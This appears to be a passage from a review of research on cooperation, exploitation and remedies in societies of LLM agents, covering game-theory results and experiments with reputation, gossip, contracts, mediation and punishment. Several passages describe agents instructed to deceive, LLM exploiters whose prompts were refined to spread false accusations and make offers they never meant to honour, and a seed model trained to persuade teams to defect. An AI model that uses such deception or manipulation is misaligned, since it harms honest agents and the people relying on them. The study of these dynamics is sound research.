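Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) prove in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that harsher retaliation against exploiters is less robust in the long run than milder retaliation. They study an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with occasional mistakes, in a very large population that follows replicator dynamics. Under these dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less.

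A strategy's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixes from which the population moves to that strategy. Dal Bó and Pujals call the basin uniformly large if there is one fixed share of newcomers that the strategy can repel for every combination of rival strategies, however patient the players are and however rare mistakes become. They prove that no unforgiving strategy has a uniformly large basin. This covers any strategy that defects forever after even one possible history, including grim trigger and always defect.

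The proof for grim trigger uses a rival that differs from it in one respect: if both players defect in the first round, the rival ignores this and starts again. The two strategies behave differently only if both players slip in that round. Suppose this has happened, 100 rounds remain, and nobody makes another mistake. The total payoffs for those rounds are:

| Player | Against the forgiving rival | Against grim trigger |
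|---|---|---|
| Forgiving rival | 300 | 99 |
| Grim trigger | 104 | 100 |

A forgiving player earns 1 point less than grim trigger would against a grim-trigger player, but 196 points more against another forgiving player. Forgiving players therefore do better once they make up more than 1/197 of the population, or about 0.5%. With 1,000 rounds left, the threshold is about 0.05%. It keeps shrinking as the game gets longer, so no fixed share of forgiving players is small enough for grim trigger to always repel.

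The invader in the theorem's proof is a more forgiving cooperator, so the theorem does not show that exploiters replace grim trigger. Even this invader would spread very slowly. If each player slips 1% of the time, both slip in the first round of only one game in 10,000. In a population of 12, chance would affect the outcome far more than such a small advantage.

At the noise level of the pairwise experiments, harshness has a more immediate drawback. The table gives long-run averages, with a 10% chance of a slip, for a population that shares one strategy and for a single constant defector that enters it. Win-stay-lose-shift is the two-player version of the All-or-None rule, so it cooperates only after rounds where both players made the same move.

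| Residents' strategy | Residents earn | A constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.60 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.60 | 2.85 |

Grim-trigger players defect for nearly the whole game, because someone defects by mistake within about five rounds on average. The exploiter gains almost nothing from them, but they also gain almost nothing from cooperating with each other. They earn about as much as constant defectors, so agents that copy the highest earner hardly favor one over the other. Tit-for-tat players forgive enough to keep a clear lead in earnings.

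Win-stay-lose-shift recovers fastest, and Dal Bó and Pujals prove that it has a uniformly large basin of attraction under certain conditions. With these payoffs, however, it is too generous. Even without noise, a constant defector alternates between earning 5 and 1 against it, for an average of 3, which is the same as each of two cooperators earns. Forgiveness therefore helps against invasion only if exploiters earn less from it than cooperators earn with each other.

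### Copying in groups of 4 and 64

In February 2026, Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to groups and found much more defection. They simulated 512 users, each with one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and either a Collective or a Selfish prompt. In each generation, the users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64 until each agent had completed four 20-round games. The simulation then converted each agent's total payoff to a scale from 0 to 1.

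Every user next looks at one other user, picked at random, and copies that user's model and prompt with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))),

where π is the payoff and β is the strength of selection, set to 1. Users with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. The user learns only which model and prompt the other has and how well they did, and draws a new strategy of that type. The model and the prompt each also have a 0.25% chance per generation of being reset at random, so no type is lost for good. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times per setting, and averaged the last 100 generations.

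| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish prompts dominated all three games and welfare was very low. Welfare in the collective-risk game was 23%, slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. Contributing nothing scores above zero because the scale's zero point is a group that falls just short of the target and wastes its contributions.

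In groups of four, welfare could be high even when most users had a Selfish prompt. In the common-pool game, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two prompts, and Gemini's strategies do well in small groups whichever prompt produced them. When the researchers raised the selection strength β to 4, Gemini with a Selfish prompt reached 87% of the population and welfare rose to 94%. In the public goods game, by contrast, stronger selection lowered welfare in groups of four from 65% to 49%.

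### Why small groups hold out

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half of all users have Collective prompts, a random group of four has a one in 16 chance of containing only Collective agents. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁹. All-Collective groups earn a lot, which can make the Collective prompt worth copying even if its users do worse than Selfish users in mixed groups.

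This can't work if Collective agents contribute every time. Averaged over random groups in the public goods game, an agent that always free-rides earns 0.5 points a round more than one that always contributes in groups of 4, and 0.97 more in groups of 64. Under the copying rule above, free-riders would grow from 1% to half of the population in about 37 generations in the small groups and 28 in the large ones. Some of the small groups contain only contributors and do well, but free-riders gain more from mixed groups than contributors gain from these.

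Small groups have an advantage only when agents respond to each other. For example, a group that uses the two GPT-5.4 Mini programs described earlier cooperates only if at least half its members are Collective. The table compares what a Collective agent and a Selfish agent would each earn over 20 rounds if half the population used each program.

| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent's own choice decides whether the group cooperates | 38% | 10% |
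| Gain from being Collective if it does | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| Loss if the group cooperates either way | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Loss if the group fails either way | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average effect of being Collective | +5.4 | −0.25 |

The programs and payoff rules are the same in both columns. In a group of four, one agent's contribution often keeps everyone else contributing, and that agent shares the benefit. One contribution rarely has that effect in a group of 64, so the Selfish program earns slightly more and spreads. Once Collective agents are clearly in the minority, most large groups fail to reach the halfway mark and cooperation disappears.

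Another test fits this account. The researchers expected the results to depend on how many games each agent played, because with few games some Collective agents would get good groups by luck. Raising the number from 4 to 16 barely changed the results, so each type's average payoff seems to matter more than lucky draws.

### Does retaliation have to hit the right target?

Pairs and groups may differ because retaliation in a two-player game hurts only the exploiter. The payoffs partly support this. A cooperative Claude agent earns about 1.1 points a round less against an aggressive agent than against a cooperative one, but it still earns 2.98 from each of its ten other matches, and the aggressive agent has no matches like these.

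In a public goods game, a free-rider earns more than every contributor in its group, whatever the others do. Contributors can therefore never out-earn it within that group by retaliating, and can earn more overall only through their payoffs in other groups.

In pairwise games with the default prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive type took over in only 2% of balanced runs. In groups of 64, the same model's Selfish type reached 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game. Because GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both kinds of experiment, the choice of models is less likely to explain the contrast.

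Still, the two designs differ in almost everything else. The pairwise games last 1,000 rounds in a population of 12 agents, and the group games last 20 rounds in a population of 512. They also use differently worded prompts and different copying rules. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or the population size explains the conflicting results.

The results in groups of four show that cooperation doesn't always require targeted retaliation. Agents in these groups also saw only the number of contributors, so they could not single anyone out, yet cooperation partly survived in the public goods game and did well in the common-pool game.

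It is also not always sufficient. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had pairs of Kimi-K2 agents write programs that could read the opponent's code before playing. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They measured what each type earned against every other type, then applied replicator dynamics to these payoffs.

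In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were stable. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. The plain payoff maximisers took over this game from every starting mix. Both games have only one opponent, so retaliation always hits the right target. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the results differ because a good reciprocal strategy is harder to write for the Coin Game. Tit-for-tat takes a few lines of code, but its equivalent on a grid has to plan movements and interpret the opponent's.

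A researcher could test whether targeting protects cooperation by keeping the groups of four, the 20 rounds and the copying rule, and varying only whether a player makes one move for the whole group or a separate move towards each member. If so, Selfish prompts should spread less when players make separate moves.

### Reputation instead of retaliation

Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game in which agents cannot retaliate directly, because the same two never meet again. An agent decides how much of its resources to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. The donor can see what fraction the recipient gave the last time it was the donor, what the recipient's partner in that encounter had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. It can therefore refuse to help an agent that has been stingy to others.

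Researchers tested three 2024 models in five runs each, with ten generations per run. In each generation, twelve agents played twelve rounds and the six richest survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three runs, while GPT-4o agents grew slightly poorer over the generations in all five. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash runs improved and then declined sharply.

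The outcome may depend on how much agents give at the start. In Claude's three successful runs, agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold ends in mutual defection. A tipping point like the one in the pairwise games would produce this pattern, but five runs are too few to establish it.

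Selection was also only part of what changed these populations. In six generations of Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But new agents also edited the advice they read. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. An exploitative norm can therefore spread among language models even without earning more, if each new agent makes the strategy slightly more selfish. The Moran process leaves this out because it copies types exactly.

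Theorists had already described another weakness of reputation. In a population where everyone gives only to agents that have been generous, an agent that gives to everybody earns just as much, because there is nobody to refuse. Indiscriminate givers can then become common by chance, which lets an exploiter take advantage of them. The same can happen to tit-for-tat in a population without noise, where unconditional cooperators earn the same 3 points. A long period without exploiters may therefore leave a population less protected than it looks.

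The rules that theorists have found stable avoid this by treating a refusal to help a bad recipient as justified, so the agent who refuses keeps its good reputation. To apply such a rule, an agent needs to know how the recipient's partners had behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the visible chain from three steps to one, Claude's cooperation increased by less and Gemini's improvement disappeared. That fits the theory, though agents can also learn more from a longer chain about how generous the population is in general.

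Letting agents pay to punish each other raised average earnings in societies of Claude agents and sharply lowered them in societies of Gemini agents. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and Claude agents in 0.06%. Because Claude agents punished so rarely, their higher earnings may have come from the threat of punishment or from chance differences between runs.

How much agents cooperate also depends on which agents they meet. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* followed 50 GPT-4o agents on different networks for 100 generations, while their strategies, written as prompts in English, French or Hindi, were copied and mutated. Cooperation persisted on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. It fluctuated most on complete networks, where everyone is connected to everyone, and on star networks, where all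 connections run through one agent. Cooperative agents tended to earn more on most networks, but not on complete or star networks. The Hindi populations drifted towards defection, so the language of a prompt may also affect which strategies spread. de Curto and de Zarza (2026), who studied societies of up to 80 agents, also found that the shape of the network affected how much agents cooperated and how equally they shared the gains.

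## What keeps one defection from spreading?

A defection spreads if it benefits the defector, other agents respond by defecting, and their defection harms agents that were still cooperating. A remedy can target any of these conditions. Contracts and mediators remove the benefit of defecting. Reputation systems identify the exploiter, so other agents can stop cooperating with it but continue cooperating with each other. Punishing only the exploiter also spares the rest, and an exploited agent can leave the interaction to end the exploitation without retaliating. Apologies and warnings about mistakes, discussed earlier, mainly help agents that have stopped cooperating to start again.

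| Remedy | What it needs | Tested against planted exploiters? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Enforceable payments that everyone accepts | Yes, in a marketplace |
| Mediation | A trusted third party that can act for the agents | Yes, in a marketplace |
| Reputation and gossip | Lasting identities and mostly honest reports | Yes |
| Paying to punish | Visible individual moves and agents willing to pay | Yes, in a marketplace |
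| Leaving | Other partners to go to | Yes, in a marketplace |
| Cooperative seed agents | A channel in which agents can argue | No |

### Making defection unprofitable

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms in the same four games as *The Memory Curse*. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played three times, and each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

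With repetition, the same players played together repeatedly and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With reputation, each agent met new partners every round and saw those partners' recent records. A fuller version also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners. With mediation and contracts, the agents proposed and voted on designs before playing.

The scores below are payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are the paper's average payoffs on the same scale.

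| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public goods | All four | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | not tested |
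| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract changes the payoffs by making players pay each other depending on their moves. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a defector has to pay a cooperating partner 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the partner does. The victim of a defection also gets the same 2 points as in mutual cooperation, so it has no loss to retaliate for.

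A mediator chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it. A well-designed mediator cooperates if every agent delegates, and defects on behalf of those who delegated if any agent refuses. This is as strict as grim trigger, but the punishment ends with the game. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest, which helps explain why mediation scored lower than contracts before selection. Most of the gap in scores comes from the public goods game.

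Contracts can also enable exploitation. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's average is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude could be too generous under contracts.

### Why changing partners hurts cooperation

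When the same two agents keep meeting, a defector has to face its victim again. If partners change every round, the victim depends on strangers, each of whom has to judge the defector's record correctly and respond to it. The average score was 0.59 when agents met repeatedly and 0.32 when they relied on reputation.

The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which gives an agent little reason to earn a good record. Apart from the Gemini models, agents defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, so many of them had a bad record from the start. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil interactions for everyone.

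The models did worse with the fuller record, perhaps because they had difficulty using the extra information. In theory, it should have helped, because agents need it to apply the earlier rule that refusing a known defector is justified.

### Why selection helped here

After the games, Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics, which made models that earned more than average more common. They could not do this for the reputation mechanism, because its games mixed all the models together. Under the other mechanisms, selection raised welfare to nearly the maximum, whereas in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied, selection had destroyed most of the welfare.

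In the repeated public goods game, Claude and the two versions of Gemini earned between 1.49 and 1.50 points against the final population, out of a possible 1.5. The other three models earned 1.24 to 1.31. Models that set off defection in their groups therefore made up a shrinking share of the population, and the more cooperative models increasingly met each other, even though no model changed its behaviour.

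These groups had only two or three members, which favours cooperation for the reasons given in the previous section. The starting population also contained no constant defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such an agent would average 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 points against grim-trigger partners, compared with 2 for cooperation, so grim-trigger agents would repel it. It could earn more than 2 against a model that keeps forgiving.

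### Identifying the exploiter through gossip

Agents that cannot see each other's records can still tell each other what they have experienced. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested this in a game much like Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. A donor can give up an amount c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The recipient then sends everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. Agents switch roles and partners each round.

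Donating can be worthwhile because a donor with a good reputation can expect help in the next round. If the next round counts γ times as much as the present one, that help is worth γb now. Donating is therefore worthwhile if γb is at least c, or γ ≥ c/b, provided that others refuse to help agents with a bad reputation.

Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated. With gossip and γ set to 0.99, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning. The four reasoning models never cooperated without gossip but cooperated 69% to 100% of the time with it. This suggests that reasoning models respond to incentives and are not uncooperative in general.

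Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always defected and never sent messages. Its recipients still reported its behaviour, and the other agents cooperated with it less and less as its defections accumulated. This shows that they could identify an exploiter, but not whether they kept cooperating with each other as much as before.

A harder test used two agents that always defected, praised each other, and falsely accused ordinary agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Agents running on the more capable models compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false accusations. But the average result doesn't rule out serious harm to individuals, such as an innocent agent that everyone refuses to cooperate with.

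Replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been told which number was good. Even when they had been told, several models cooperated less than with full messages. Unlike a single number, a written message can give the context of a refusal.

### How a false report could start a cascade

Suppose every donor refuses any recipient that someone has reported for defecting. An exploiter falsely reports agent A, which has always donated. In the next round, B refuses to donate to A. A truthfully reports the refusal, so B has a bad record too. When B becomes a recipient, C refuses it and also gets a bad record.

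Whenever an agent with a bad record is a recipient, it spoils another agent's record. In a large population, the number of agents with bad records would grow from 1 to 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 over five rounds. Only the first report is a lie, and the spread would continue even if the exploiter left after sending it.

The rule that justifies such refusals would stop the spread because B would keep its good standing, but A would still lose its partners over something it had not done. To protect A as well, the others would need to check the original report or know that the accuser was unreliable.

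### Reputation with little gossip

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, relied more on direct experience. In their system, RepuNet, 20 GPT-4o mini agents described each other's reputations in words, scored them from −1 to 1, and used these judgements to decide whom to stay connected to. Some agents started out prosocial and others self-interested.

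| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations, but with gossip | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept their own judgements of each other. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of gossip was positive, so it would mostly have helped agents find good partners rather than avoid bad ones. Agents with low reputations lost their connections, but the self-interested agents could change their behaviour to improve their standing. Ren and colleagues did not include an agent that defected regardless of its reputation.

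### Eight remedies in a marketplace with exploiters

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested several remedies against the same exploiters in a simulated marketplace. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received a trade offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. After 50 rounds, the researchers began adding scripted exploiters that never delivered. By round 151, 16 of the 34 agents were exploiters.

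The table shows the average utility of an honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Remedy | Rounds 1–50, no exploiters | Rounds 151–200, 16 exploiters | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Cutting trade links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
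| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Much of this ranking existed before any exploiter arrived, so the totals mainly show how well a market works with each remedy. The change between the first and last 50 rounds better measures resistance to exploiters. Even with messages only, honest agents lost just 11%. Agents in every condition could see how often each partner had cheated them, and refusing to trade with one agent did not hurt anyone else. Retaliation therefore had less opportunity to spread in this market than in a public goods game.

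When both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, neither could cheat. About 58% of trades used the mediator, and the defection rate in the rest was 0.0%. Since the exploiters never delivered, honest agents must have almost never traded with them directly.

Contracts did much worse here than in the games of Tewolde and colleagues. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts and 12,563 with only messages. They rejected about 15% of proposed contracts and let another 15% expire. They also broke 21% of the contracts that reached delivery, although they lost 6 points for doing so, twice the value of a unit of goods. Each trade here needed its own contract, which took several steps, whereas one contract covered the whole game in the earlier experiment. But the contract market did not get worse as exploiters arrived, so its weakness was low trade rather than poor protection.

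Ng and Shen next replaced the scripted exploiters with language-model agents and rewrote their instructions six times to find a stronger attack on mediation. Under the most damaging instructions, the agents cited real trades and added uncheckable claims about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also sent tempting proposals that they never meant to honour.

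In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less than in the run with scripted exploiters. This is the closest evidence here that false reports can turn honest agents away from each other. Total utility fell by 13.3%, but the market kept working. The size of that loss is uncertain because the researchers ran each version only once. Utility was 14% higher with their first version of the attack, which was meant to do harm, so chance differences between runs may be as large as the attack's effect. They also did not test the strongest attack on a market without mediation, so the results don't show how much the mediator protected the market.

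### Leaving an exploiter

Letting agents cut trade links worked second best in the marketplace, where honest agents then earned almost as much with 16 exploiters present as with none. They could also see public reputation scores in this condition, but scores alone did worse than messages alone, so the ability to cut links probably accounted for most of the benefit.

Leaving protects the agent that leaves, but it may not stop the exploiter. Suppose everyone leaves a partner after its first defection, but the exploiter immediately finds a new partner that doesn't know its history. With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, the exploiter earns 5 points every round, while agents in cooperating pairs earn 3 each. If finding a new partner takes one idle round, the exploiter's average falls to 2.5, which is less than cooperators earn. Exit therefore works best if new partners are hard to find or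 can recognise an exploiter. It is less precise in a public goods game, because an agent can't leave one member without leaving the whole group.

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma could end a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. The six agents in each tournament ran the same small open model. Being able to leave was not enough to produce high cooperation. Average cooperation ranged from 13% to 59%, depending on the model and on whether the agents played for themselves, for a team or for both.

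The experiment can't show whether exit helped, because agents could leave in every condition. Each agent also had too few rounds to play all its matches to the end, so some departures may have had nothing to do with defection. The experiment did not include a planted exploiter.

### Paying to punish

An agent has to pay to punish a free-rider, so each agent is better off if another does it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, every agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group with them, where it could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or give that member 1.

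Each agent started every round with 40 tokens and could contribute 20 of them. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, so the tokens lost to punishment can be estimated from the reported contributions and earnings. The last column gives this estimate.

| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Tokens lost to punishment, per agent and round |
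|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
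| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o nearly always joined the group with sanctions and contributed steadily, but they used the sanctions almost entirely to reward others. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The two o1 models mostly avoided the group with sanctions and often free-rode (contributed 5 tokens or less).

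The paper concludes that reasoning models cooperate less, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with more reasoning. Its earnings still fell, from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round. At the highest reasoning setting, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment can therefore reduce a group's earnings by more than cooperation raises them.

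The experiment doesn't show that sanctions caused the high contributions, because Llama 3.3 might have contributed just as much without them. The experiment included no constant defector, and the researchers changed the agents' labels every round, so the agents couldn't track a repeat offender. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and among the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, those without reasoning defected about as readily as those with it.

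Paying to punish also came last in the marketplace. Honest agents may have been punishing each other, which is a more likely explanation than Ng and Shen's, that agents left the cost of punishment to others. If nobody had punished, honest agents should have done about as well as with messages only, but they earned 189 instead of 318 in the first 50 rounds, when there were no exploiters to punish. With only one run, the difference could also be chance.

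### Agents that argue for restraint

A group may also resist a cascade if some of its members persuade the others to keep cooperating. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-14B model on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. They placed this "seed" agent in a team with four unmodified agents. The team discussed each move and then voted on whether to cooperate with another team. The seed raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%.

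When the seed could vote and state its choice but not argue for it, cooperation reached only 38%, so its arguments account for most of the increase. Some of the effect lasted after the seed was removed. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with one seed, the rate fell from 92.6% to 64.3% after an ordinary agent replaced it. The remaining agents could still see the result of the previous round, so they may have cooperated because that round had succeeded rather than because they had adopted a lasting norm.

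Seeds were much less effective when agents met in pairs than when they spoke to a whole team. In a simulation of 100 agents that traded to survive, trade between ordinary agents hardly improved until half the agents were seeds. A seed can address everyone at once in a team discussion, but only one partner at a time in a trade.

These seeds might also make a group easier to exploit. Hsing and colleagues chose training examples in which agents cooperated whatever their opponents did, and removed examples with retaliatory reasoning. Against a team that always defects, constant cooperation would lose 150 points over the ten rounds, while constant defection would lose 75. A seed that argued for patience after one defection and refusal after several would be safer, but they did not train one.

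The same method can spread defection. The researchers trained another seed to argue for defection and placed it among Llama 3.1 8B agents, whose cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. The team decided by majority vote, so the seed could not have caused the drop with its own vote. The researchers did not put a cooperative and an uncooperative seed in the same team, so it is unclear which would have prevailed.
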